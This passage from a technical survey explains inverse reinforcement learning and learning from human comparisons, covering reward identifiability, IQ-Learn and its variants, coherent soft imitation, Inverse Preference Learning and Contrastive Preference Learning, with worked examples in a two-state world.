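The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that with estimated policies the answer is reliable only if the linear system is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in its inputs cause only small errors in its solution. Suppose the switch in A fails only one time in a hundred instead of always. The settings are still value-distinguishing, but solving the equations for v(B) − v(A) now multiplies any error in the new log-odds of switching in A by 200 instead of 2. An error of 0.01 in those log-odds shifts the answer by 2, more than twice the gap of 0.924 between the first two normalisations in the table. The observer should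 therefore look for large changes in the dynamics.

### What a deadline reveals

An agent with a deadline also provides this kind of information, because its behaviour changes as the end approaches. Suppose an agent in the original two-state world earns 1 for staying in B and nothing otherwise, and the episode ends after a known step. On the last step in A, neither action earns anything, so the agent chooses each with probability ½. One step earlier, it switches to B with probability 0.577, because it could still earn something there. The log-odds of switching are therefore 0.310 at the earlier step and 0 at the last. The rewards are the same at both steps, so the difference must come from the discounted value of the next state. The last-step values therefore satisfy ½(v(B) − v(A)) = 0.310.

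On the last step there are no later steps to account for, so the reward is log π(a|s) + v(s). In B the agent stays with probability 0.731 on that step. Together with v(B) − v(A) = 0.620, this implies that the reward for staying in B is 1 higher than for each of the other three choices, which is correct.

The calculation works only if the reward is the same at every step. If it could change over time, the observer could choose a separate v for each step before the deadline, and the rewards would be as ambiguous as before. Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon studied rewards that don't change over time in deterministic worlds in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), assuming the agent receives nothing after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random dynamics and to any known final reward.

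Their theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from its starting point in the same number of steps. It also requires that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of time spent in each state. Each sequence gives a list of the discounted expected visits to each state, and if there are n states, n of these lists must be linearly independent. The reward is then unique up to a constant, provided that some constant reward fits the behaviour.

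In a deterministic world where the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 is enough. A horizon of 2 is therefore enough for the two-state world, which matches the example. A world with loops where the agent can't stay in place may need a longer horizon. Cao and colleagues use a horizon of 7 for an example with three states and loops of two and three steps. The mornings and evenings remain indistinguishable at any horizon, because the agent can't reach both kinds of state in the same number of steps.

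### Rewards that change a few times

A reward that changes only occasionally is a middle ground between a constant reward and one that can vary freely. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward with the fewest changes that explains a time-varying policy. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps until it reaches the beginning. They prove that the result has the fewest possible changes and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. More than one reward may achieve this minimum, however, because the algorithm accepts any reward that fits a given stretch.

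The experiment used a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. It also found all five from 8 million recorded trajectories, but it found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It needs so much data because it estimates a separate set of action probabilities for each state at each step.

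Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few unknown features, with weights that vary over time. A matrix whose columns each hold the rewards at one time step then has low rank. Minimising the rank is intractable in general, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

To test transfer, they recovered rewards from the exact policy of an agent on an open grid. The agent's preferences for a home square and a water square drifted over time. They then computed the policies that these rewards imply on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that hold the agent in place 80% of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood, under these policies, of the behavior of an agent with the true reward, so higher is better.

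| Source of the predicted policy | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for drifting rewards, state-only | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy method, constant state-only reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one on both grids. The constant state-only reward predicted worse than copying the old policy, because the method assumed that the reward stayed constant while the agent's preferences drifted. The true reward was itself state-only, so this result is not evidence against state-only rewards in general.

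### Learning from many agents at once

One agent's demonstrations may leave much of the world unvisited. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) combine data from many agents who share the same dynamics but have different rewards, such as commuters on one transport network. They assume that each agent's log-odds between actions are a weighted combination of a few patterns shared by all agents. One commuter's behaviour at a station can then help predict what another would do there, even if the second has never visited it.

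Tran and colleagues select a reward from each agent's class with the same kind of normalisation as GenPQR, which they assume holds for every agent, because the low-rank assumption does not select one. Under a fixed normalisation, the reward is a linear function of log π plus a constant term, so they compute a reward for each shared pattern and combine these rewards using each agent's weights. With 128 agents, this was about 4 to 13 times faster than running GenPQR separately for each one.

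The method is fast because it uses log-odds relative to a reference action in place of log π. The two differ by a function of the state, and adding such a function to a reward is not generally potential shaping, so the resulting reward can fall outside the shaping class. For the 0.8 policy with staying as the reference action, a soft-optimal agent under this reward moves to B with probability 2/3 instead of 0.8, even before the dynamics change. Tran and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and report that it had little or no effect on reward recovery in their experiments.

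In a simulated recommender system, they tested transfer by offering each user steadily less of their favourite genre, which pushed users towards states their own demonstrations had rarely covered. For every 10 percentage points more time in such states, the return fell by about 17 points for IQ-Learn and 18 for separate GenPQR, while the combined method showed no clear decline. They ran this test in only one of their three environments, because plausible changes to the other two did not move the agents far enough from familiar states. They also compared recovered rewards with the true ones in all three environments, and the combined method did best in states that an agent had not visited itself. But they normalised the true rewards in the same way before the comparison, so a wrong normalisation would not have lowered the scores.

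## Learning a Q-function from demonstrations

IQ-Learn (2021), which uses a penalty to select a reward, trains a single Q-function on demonstrations and derives both the policy and the reward from it. Earlier methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) train a reward and a policy against each other. Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid adversarial training because it is often unstable and sensitive to small implementation choices.

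### From two unknowns to one

Their argument starts from the same objective as GAIL. For a policy π, let ρ_π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Write E_π for an average weighted by these shares, and ρ_E and E_E for the same quantities under the demonstrator's policy. With λ = 1, the objective is

max over r, min over π: E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

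Here H(π) is the average entropy E_π[−log π(a|s)], and ψ is a penalty on the reward. For a given reward, the inner minimisation finds the soft-optimal policy. The outer maximisation finds the reward for which the demonstrator's expected reward, minus the penalty, comes closest to that policy's expected reward plus entropy.

Garg and colleagues use penalties averaged over the demonstrator's states and actions. The first and last terms then combine into E_E[φ(r)], where φ is concave. For a squared penalty of weight c, φ(r) = r − cr². They next eliminate the reward, and then the policy.

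1. For a fixed policy, every reward equals T^πQ for exactly one Q, so T^πQ can replace r throughout.
2. Averaged over the policy's actions, T^πQ − log π equals V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s')]. Along a path, each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the value of the initial state s₀ survives:

   E_π[T^πQ] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)].

3. The objective is now E_E[φ(T^πQ)] − (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)]. For a fixed Q, the softmax π_Q gives the highest soft value V^π(s) in every state at once. A higher soft value lowers T^πQ and also lowers the second term, so π_Q is the minimising policy, provided that φ never decreases.
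4. Substituting π_Q leaves an objective in Q alone:

   J*(Q) = E_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V*(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V*(s₀)], with V*(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

The coin-tosser in the two-state world illustrates the second step. If it starts in A, it spends an eighth of its discounted time staying in B, so its average reward is 0.125. Adding the entropy of 0.693 gives 0.818, half its soft value of 1.636 in A.

In the third step, changing the policy while holding Q fixed also changes the reward T^πQ, so the inner problem is no longer the original one. Garg and colleagues prove that both versions still have the same saddle point, a pair from which neither side can improve by changing alone. The condition on φ is also a problem for the squared penalty, because r − cr² decreases once r exceeds 1/(2c). They show that the best reward against any policy satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E. This ratio is never negative,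 so the best reward never exceeds 1/(2c).

J* is concave wherever φ does not decrease, because the log-sum-exp is convex and enters with a minus sign. Gradient ascent on a table of Q-values in that region therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This guarantee doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, because Q is generally nonlinear in those weights. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is usually intractable, so IQ-Learn makes a further approximation by training a separate policy to stay close to π_Q.

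### What the likelihood leaves open

The cancellation in the second step works for any policy's shares of time, including the demonstrator's. One can therefore replace (1 − γ)E[V*(s₀)] by the demonstrator's average of V*(s) − γV*(s'). The terms in γV*(s') then cancel, and with the squared penalty the method has to minimise

−E_E[Q(s,a) − V*(s)] + cE_E[(Q(s,a) − γE[V*(s')])²].

This objective is called offline because it requires only recorded demonstrations and no further contact with the environment. In its first part, Q(s,a) − V*(s) is log π_Q(a|s), so minimising that part makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, exactly as behavioral cloning does.

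Kang concludes that every reward in the shaping class fits the demonstrations equally well, because adding any function v(s) to Q leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. Only the penalty determines which of these rewards is chosen, and Kang calls this choice "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification of the ground-truth reward". The same is true of the online objective, because the two objectives are equal when the averages are exact.

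In the two-state world we can calculate what the squared penalty prefers. Take the agent that moves to B, or stays there, with probability 0.8, and suppose there are unlimited demonstrations. At the optimum, the condition on φ' gives the reward

r(s,a) = (1 − ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)) / (2c).

The reward is positive where the learned policy spends less time than the demonstrator and negative where it spends more. If the learner matched the demonstrator exactly, every reward would be zero, but a soft-optimal agent with zero reward chooses its actions uniformly at random. A finite penalty therefore keeps the learner from matching the demonstrator exactly. As c goes to zero, the mismatch disappears, and the learned reward approaches the one in the shaping class with the smallest mean square, weighted by where the demonstrator spends its time.

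| Demonstrations start in | Weight c | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Learned probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¼ | −0.81 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| A | Near 0 | −1.11 | 0.08 | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.80 |
| B | Near 0 | −1.54 | −0.58 | 0.28 | −0.68 | 0.80 |

The last two rows come from the same agent with the same policy. They differ only because an agent that starts in A spends 60% of its discounted time in A, while one that starts in B spends 10% there, and the penalty weights the rewards accordingly. If the switch in A later broke, the second row would imply that the agent still chooses it with probability 0.77, and the third row would imply 0.72. The agent's preferences are the same in both rows, so at least one of these predictions must be wrong.

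The formula also implies that the demonstrator's average reward is zero whenever the learner only does things that the demonstrator also does. It would therefore assign the same average reward to a demonstrator that earns 1 at every step and one that earns nothing.

The reward depends on the choice of penalty. Garg and colleagues match a bound on the reward, a limit on how fast it can vary, and the squared penalty to three standard distances between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions. If the learner takes an action half as often as the demonstrator, the reward is 1 under the squared penalty with c = ¼, 0.414 under a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, and 0.405 under one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the learner takes the action twice as often, the rewards are −2, −0.293 and −0.288. The versions using these three penalties had similar returns in a simulated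 moon-landing task with a single demonstration, so good imitation is weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

### One expert trajectory

The 2021 experiments by Garg and colleagues began with imitation on five tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each method received one expert trajectory and could train in the simulator. The scores are average returns under the true reward. ValueDICE, from 2020, also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially.

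| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The gap was widest on Humanoid, where a simulated body has to learn to walk. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE's score rose to 2,001, about the same as behavioral cloning's 2,057, while IQ-Learn scored 5,288. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert in Pong (19 points against 21) but not in BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295).

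The MuJoCo experts were programs trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, so assuming that the demonstrator was roughly soft-optimal was more plausible here than it would be for a person.

Garg and colleagues also adapted the objective to rewards that depend only on the state. They replaced the demonstrator's actions in the formula with the learner's own, so the method needs only a record of the states the demonstrator visited. On Hopper, it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten. Leaving out the actions lowered the score a lot with one demonstration but only a little with ten.

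### What a correlation of 0.99 can show

Garg and colleagues compared the rewards IQ-Learn recovered with the true rewards. On Hopper, with ten demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99, against 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a method that gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated actions and 0 to the learner's. On other tasks, IQ-Learn's correlation ranged from 0.99 on pole balancing to 0.67 on Pong.

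The Hopper figure compares the total rewards of whole episodes, so it doesn't show most of the effect of potential shaping. Over a long episode, the discounted shaping terms add up to approximately v of the starting state. If all episodes start in similar states, any two rewards in the same shaping class therefore give almost perfectly correlated discounted totals, even if they differ greatly at individual steps.

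Suppose the two-state agent's true reward depends only on the state, and is 2.773 in B and zero in A. The reward in the table's second row belongs to the same class. Over long episodes that start in A, the discounted totals of the two rewards differ by a constant, so their correlation is 1. The correlation between the two rewards at individual steps, weighted by the demonstrator's time, is only 0.38. The v terms cancel less completely in undiscounted totals, which retain a fraction 1 − γ of v at every intermediate state.

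Hopper's reward also includes a bonus for each step that the robot stays upright. Long episodes score well under almost any reward that is positive on average, which raises the correlation further. Correlations also don't depend on the scale of the reward, even though the scale relative to the temperature affects how a soft-optimal agent behaves.

A high correlation between episode totals shows that the recovered reward ranks whole attempts in nearly the right order in the environment where the method learned it, which is useful for comparing policies there. The correlation does not test whether the reward transfers to other environments, and Garg and colleagues warn that their rewards depend on the dynamics.

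In a more direct comparison in a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those from Ziebart's original maximum-entropy algorithm. It was more than three times as fast because it skips the planning calculation for each trial reward. This supports the claim about speed, but agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either found the true reward.

### Unbounded rewards

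The squared penalty in the derivation covers only the demonstrator's states and actions. With c = ½, the formula for the optimal reward gives 1 − 100 = −99 for something the learner does a hundred times as often as the demonstrator. The reward has no lower limit, and such mismatches are common early in training. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues therefore also penalised rewards on the learner's own states and actions, but they did not work out how this affected the theory.

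Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked it out. If half of the penalty falls on each side, the optimal reward becomes

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π).

This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = ½, the same mismatch now gives −1.96 instead of −99.

Completing the square in the new objective shows that the method fits the implicit reward T^πQ by least squares to a target of 1/c on the demonstrator's actions and −1/c on the learner's. An action that both take equally often is fitted to both targets, so its reward settles at zero. This makes the practical algorithm of Garg and colleagues closely related to SQIL, which they had criticised for using fixed rewards of 1 and 0 because they said these could make training unstable near the end.

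In this description, the implicit reward measures how well one can tell the demonstrator from the current learner. It still satisfies the Bellman equation, so the mathematics of T^π still holds, but its values depend on both what the demonstrator wants and how far training has progressed.

The wider penalty also means that the closed-form policy, the softmax of Q, is no longer correct, because the penalty now depends on where the learner goes. The inner problem becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward r + (c/2)r² instead of r. With c = 1, rewards of −1, 0 and 1 act like −0.5, 0 and 1.5, which keeps their order but changes their spacing. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct for this by training an additional critic, a network that estimates the discounted sum of the squared rewards.

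### When episodes end

An episode can end because a robot falls over or a drone crashes. In the theory, the agent then stays in an absorbing state forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that many imitation methods, including IQ-Learn, implicitly give absorbing states a reward of zero.

Assigning zero to the end of an episode biases the learner toward ending early if other rewards are mostly negative. Suppose a struggling learner receives a reward of −2 at each step and γ = 0.99. Continuing for 50 steps is worth about −79, while falling over at once is worth 0, so the learner learns to fall. If the rewards are mostly positive, it instead prolongs episodes that the demonstrator would finish.

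With fixed target rewards, one can calculate the value of an absorbing state instead of assuming it. If the learner receives a reward of −2 at every step after a fall and the discount factor is 0.99, the state is worth −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200, so the learner can no longer escape negative rewards by falling. The targets also limit how large Q-values can plausibly be, so LS-IQ clips estimates outside that range. Clipping requires separating the ordinary Q-function from the entropy part, which the targets do not bound. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that LS-IQ outperformed earlier methods, particularly in environments with absorbing states.

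Later users still had trouble handling the ends of episodes. *RAPID* (2025) applies LS-IQ to fast, camera-guided drone flight, where flights often end at a goal or in a collision. It reports that estimating an absorbing state's value recursively from its own current estimate often causes instability.

### One next state at a time

The penalty contains the square of Q(s,a) − γE[V*(s')], but a recorded transition supplies only one next state. Replacing the expectation with the value of that state does no harm in the linear part of the objective, where the errors average out, but it biases the squared part. As Kang shows for squared Bellman errors in general, the square computed from a single sample is on average too large by γ² times the variance of V*(s').

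Suppose an action has reward 1 and leads with equal probability to two states whose soft values differ by 10. The squared reward should be 1, but with γ = 0.99 the variance term adds 24.5. Training can reduce this term by making the two states' values more alike, even though this does not improve the log-likelihood. The bias therefore affects exactly the part of Q that the demonstrations do not determine. The bias disappears when the next state is certain.

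The fix Kang describes is to train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V*(s') from the current state and action. The squared errors of these predictions estimate the variance, and the method subtracts them. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

Kang uses the correction in an algorithm called GLADIUS, which also replaces IQ-Learn's penalty. It keeps the log-likelihood and adds the squared error in the Bellman equation of an anchor action with known reward g(s):

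−log π_Q(a|s) + (g(s) + γE[V*(s')] − Q(s,a))², with the second term only where a is the anchor.

If the averages are exact and the assumed anchor rewards are correct, the minimum gives the true reward wherever the demonstrator goes. IQ-Learn doesn't guarantee this, even with unlimited data.

### States outside the demonstrations

The log-likelihood of the demonstrations does not depend on what the policy does in states that the demonstrator never visited. Garg and colleagues give an example with three states and episodes of 100 steps. The demonstrator goes from the first state to the second and collects a reward at every step. The same first action leads to a third state with probability one half, but this did not happen in the single recorded episode. Behavioral cloning never learned to leave the third state and averaged a return of 54. IQ-Learn and SQIL, which could interact with the environment,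 both scored 100.

The target rewards in LS-IQ help explain how practice makes up for missing demonstrations. In an unfamiliar state, every action has the same low target reward, so the differences between Q-values come from what happens next. An action that leads back to the demonstrated states gets a higher Q-value because the target rewards there are higher. Since the demonstrator never acted in the unfamiliar state, this information comes from the dynamics and from the assumption that familiar states are good.

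Garg and colleagues also set the discount to zero in a pole-balancing task, using one demonstrated trajectory and no interaction with the environment. Training became unstable and the return fell sharply, whereas training with γ = 0.99 converged. In the offline objective with the squared penalty, the discount appears only in the penalty. The penalty can therefore matter a great deal for imitation, even though it provides no evidence about which reward is true.

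### Cloning first

One can also take the likelihood part at face value, fit the policy first and calculate a reward from it. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, train a behavioral clone q and then keep the following reward fixed:

r(s,a) = λ(log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)).

The prior p is usually uniform over the actions. For a finite set of actions, the second term is then constant, so the reward is the shaping-class member λ log π plus a constant. This reward is called coherent because the clone is soft-optimal for it. The same formula gives the clone's soft Q-function, measured relative to the prior, so one round of cloning supplies a policy, a reward and a starting point for the critic. The reward stays fixed during later training, so the reward and policy are not trained against each other.

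The prior matters most in states the demonstrations don't cover. Watson and colleagues want the clone to return to the prior there, so that every action has a reward of zero. In familiar states, demonstrated actions should have positive rewards and other actions negative ones. Ordinary neural networks may instead extrapolate confidently to unfamiliar states, so Watson and colleagues designed policy networks that revert to the prior. The demonstrator must also be fairly consistent for the rewards to have the intended signs. The two-state agent chooses its less frequent action with probability 0.2, against a prior of 0.5, so that action has a reward of −0.916 even though it appears in the demonstrations.

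The algorithm has a separate temperature for the refinement stage, which may explain how such a reward could improve the clone. If refinement used the same temperature as cloning, exact reinforcement learning would return the clone with its mistakes.

Suppose the demonstrations cover only the two-state agent's choices in B, so the clone stays there with probability 0.8 and chooses each action in A with probability 0.5. Staying in B earns a reward of 0.470, leaving it earns −0.916, and both actions in A earn zero. At a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal agent still chooses evenly in A. At 0.1, it moves from A to B with probability 0.91, because the rewards in B now outweigh the entropy bonus. It also stays in B almost every time, rather than with probability 0.8. Refinement thus gives the agent a preference in A, where it had no demonstrations, but also removes variety in B that the demonstrator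 may have intended.

Watson and colleagues report that the method performs well in simulated control tasks, including some with images as input, and needs little tuning compared with adversarial methods. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to harder tasks on which large robot policies benefit from further training. It describes the coherent reward as a shaped version of the true one, with the same optimal policy. This is true if the clone equals the demonstrator's policy and the demonstrator is soft-optimal. In states the demonstrations don't cover, the coherent reward is a shaped version of some reward for which the clone's behavior would be soft-optimal.

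### One quantity after another

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids alternating between reward and policy, but it recovers the Q-function, the soft value and the reward in sequence. The method works with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand. It begins with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, the policy learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its log-probability fastest.

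For a soft-optimal demonstrator, log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ. Since V(s) does not depend on the action, the slope of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, called the score, equals the slope of Q divided by λ. Chen and colleagues train a Q-network to satisfy this relation. They also require demonstrated actions to have higher Q-values than slightly altered ones, by a small margin.

The soft value is then an integral over all actions, which they avoid computing. With a reference policy μ, such as a uniform one, the soft value is the number v that minimises the average of exp(z) − z − 1 over actions drawn from μ, where z = (Q − v)/λ. Setting the derivative to zero makes the average of exp(z) equal to 1, and solving for v gives the log-sum-exp, weighted by μ. For the translator's scores of log 30 and log 6 and a uniform μ, v = log 18, since 30/18 and 6/18 average to 1. A network can therefore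 learn v from sampled actions.

Slopes determine Q only up to an offset that depends on the state. The second stage of the method estimates this offset and adds it to both Q and V. The third stage computes the reward from the Bellman equation. In the chosen set-up, absorbing states have zero reward, which fixes their value, but the demonstrator's choices do not determine the value of any other state. The offset must therefore depend on some further criterion, just as IQ-Learn's reward depends on its penalty.

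Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simulated benchmarks: maze navigation, kitchen tasks with a robot arm, turning a pen in a robot hand, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. They report that in most settings it trained two to three times faster than the fastest competing methods, and that the rewards it recovered were at least as good as those of the best competitors. It trains only on recorded trajectories, so unlike online IQ-Learn, it cannot learn by practice what to do in states that the recordings miss.

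## Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Few people can steer a robot arm well enough to demonstrate a task, but most can watch two short recordings and choose the better one. Methods that learn from such choices usually train a reward model first. Inverse Preference Learning instead trains a Q-function and assumes that people compare the rewards in the two recordings. Contrastive Preference Learning trains only a policy and assumes that people compare the quality of the decisions. Comparisons may reveal more about the reward than a policy does, depending on which assumption is correct.

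### The Bradley–Terry model

A segment σ is a short run of behaviour, with k states and the action taken in each. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model of paired choices in 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the choice a softmax over the two scores. Most researchers take the score to be the sum of the rewards in the segment, R(σ), so that

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)).

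The log-odds of preferring σ₁ are therefore R(σ₁) − R(σ₂). If the two sums are equal, the probability of preferring σ₁ is one half, and if R(σ₁) is larger by log 4, the probability is 0.8. The unit of reward depends on how inconsistently the person chooses, since someone who always picks the option with the higher sum chooses as if every difference were very large.

The standard method fits a reward network to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, then trains a policy on that reward. Errors in the reward network carry over to the Q-function and from there to the policy.

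### Putting a Q-function into the model

In Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), Hejna and Sadigh replace each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with T^πQ, the reward that Q implies under the policy π. A segment's score is then the sum of Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')] over its steps. For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one Q, so adjusting Q to make the recorded choices more probable is equivalent to adjusting the reward.

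IPL alternates between fitting Q and improving the policy, because Q can fit the choices well under a fixed policy that is bad. Its convergence proof assumes that a single reward r* fits the choices best.

1. With the policy held at π₁, the best-fitting Q is the Q-function of r* under π₁.
2. The algorithm uses this Q to find a better policy, π₂.
3. It fits Q again. The choices haven't changed, so r* is still the best-fitting reward, and the new Q is the Q-function of r* under π₂.

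Repeating these steps is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on r*, although the algorithm never stores r*. In the two-state world, replacing the coin toss with the softmax of Q lowered the implicit reward for staying in B from 1 to 0.908. Refitting restores it to 1 by raising the Q-value from 2.068 to 2.230, already close to the soft-optimal 2.231.

The proof requires a complete refit after every policy change. The practical algorithm instead alternates small updates, so its implicit reward shifts during training.

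### Why the method needs a penalty

Comparisons alone do not determine a unique r*. Adding a constant to every reward raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same while all the Q-values rise. If the recorded choices never conflict, there is also no best fit, because larger rewards always fit a little better. IPL therefore adds a penalty on the squared implicit rewards, which makes the minimum unique if the penalty covers every state and action.

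The penalty also shrinks reward differences that the choices support. Suppose a person prefers one single-step segment to another 80% of the time, which implies a reward gap of log 4, or 1.386. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the two squared rewards, the best-fitting rewards are 0.449 and −0.449. This reduces the gap to 0.897, and the model predicts that the person prefers the first segment only 71% of the time.

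Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets for which people had compared 100 or 500 pairs of segments. Four datasets come from simulated bodies that hop or walk, and four from a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five runs. Preference Transformer is a larger model whose rewards can depend on earlier steps, and the team that built it reported its scores.

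| Dataset | True reward | Reward network | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 83.1 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, partly expert data | 73.6 | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay data | 73.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, partly expert data | 107.8 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift cube, skilled operators | 96.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift cube, mixed operators | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
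| Move can, skilled operators | 74.5 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| Move can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |

IPL roughly matched or beat the reward network on six datasets and did clearly worse on two. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2, and it had less than a tenth as many parameters as Preference Transformer. Small differences in the table mean little, since on the second row training on the true reward gave a lower score than training on a learned one, with a standard deviation of 41.5.

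Without the penalty, IPL's score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on the hopper's replay data and from 57.6 to 13.8 on the can task with mixed operators.

In a further test on five simulated robot tasks, a script made between 500 and 4,000 comparisons. With 4,000, IPL succeeded at pressing a button 90.2% of the time, against 78.3% for the reward network, but did slightly worse at sweeping an object into place (65.9% against 70.8%). The script always chose the segment with the higher summed reward, so the test measures how well IPL learns when its assumption holds, without checking whether the assumption describes people.

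### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The sum of a segment's rewards leaves out where the segment starts and ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two cars near a brick wall in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has received a penalty, so a judge who sums rewards prefers the first.

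They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, the amount by which its decisions fall short of optimal ones. Regret is minus the sum of the advantages Q*(s,a) − V*(s). If the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discount, the values of intermediate states cancel, and the sum of the advantages is

R(σ) + V*(end) − V*(start).

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. When outcomes are random, regret also excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

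The two models can rank segments in opposite ways. One example uses the two-state agent that chooses B with probability 0.8 and assumes its reward is the state-only one, which is log 16 (2.773) for either action in B and zero in A. The example compares two one-step segments.

| Segment | Summed reward | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave B for A | 2.773 | −1.609 |
| Leave A for B | 0 | −0.223 |

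A person who sums rewards prefers the first segment with probability 16/17, or 0.94, because its one step takes place in B. A person who judges by regret prefers it with probability 0.20, because leaving B gives up the rewards of staying there.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

The soft advantage of a soft-optimal agent is λ log π(a|s). Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, put this into the regret model, so that the score of a segment is

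λ Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t).

Training learns only the policy, without a reward model, Q-function or model of the dynamics. It raises the probabilities of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected segments. When each segment is one action and both start from the same state, the method reduces to Direct Preference Optimization, which developers use to train language models. The constant that caused problems in IPL cannot arise here, because adding a nonzero constant to every log π would stop the probabilities from summing to one.

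Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the policy if people follow the regret model. They omit a discount factor when summing over a segment's last action, but the theorem still holds for a simpler reason. If two segments differ only in their last action, a or b in state s, their scores differ by a known multiple of log π(a|s) − log π(b|s). Because probabilities sum to one, these differences determine the policy in s. Working backwards through the segments then gives the policy in states that can't come last.

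When comparisons are limited, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions that are not in the data. The method breaks these ties by multiplying the score of each rejected segment by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount then improves the fit, so the policy stays closer to the recorded actions.

The main experiments used six robot tasks, segments of 64 steps, and recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A trained expert's Q-function supplied choices based on regret, so the choices again followed the method's own assumption. When the robot had direct access to the state and each segment appeared in only one comparison, Contrastive Preference Learning did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods did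 about equally well on most tasks. On images, the contrastive method trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the other method.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret but the software fits a reward as if they summed rewards, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage.

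If the estimated advantage is exact, mistaking it for a reward does no harm in the original environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards gets at most zero in total, and gets zero only by always taking a best action, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. Like λ log π for a soft-optimal agent, the advantage is a shaped version of the true reward that gives every state a value of zero, so the discount no longer matters. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why methods based on summed rewards work well even if people do not sum rewards.

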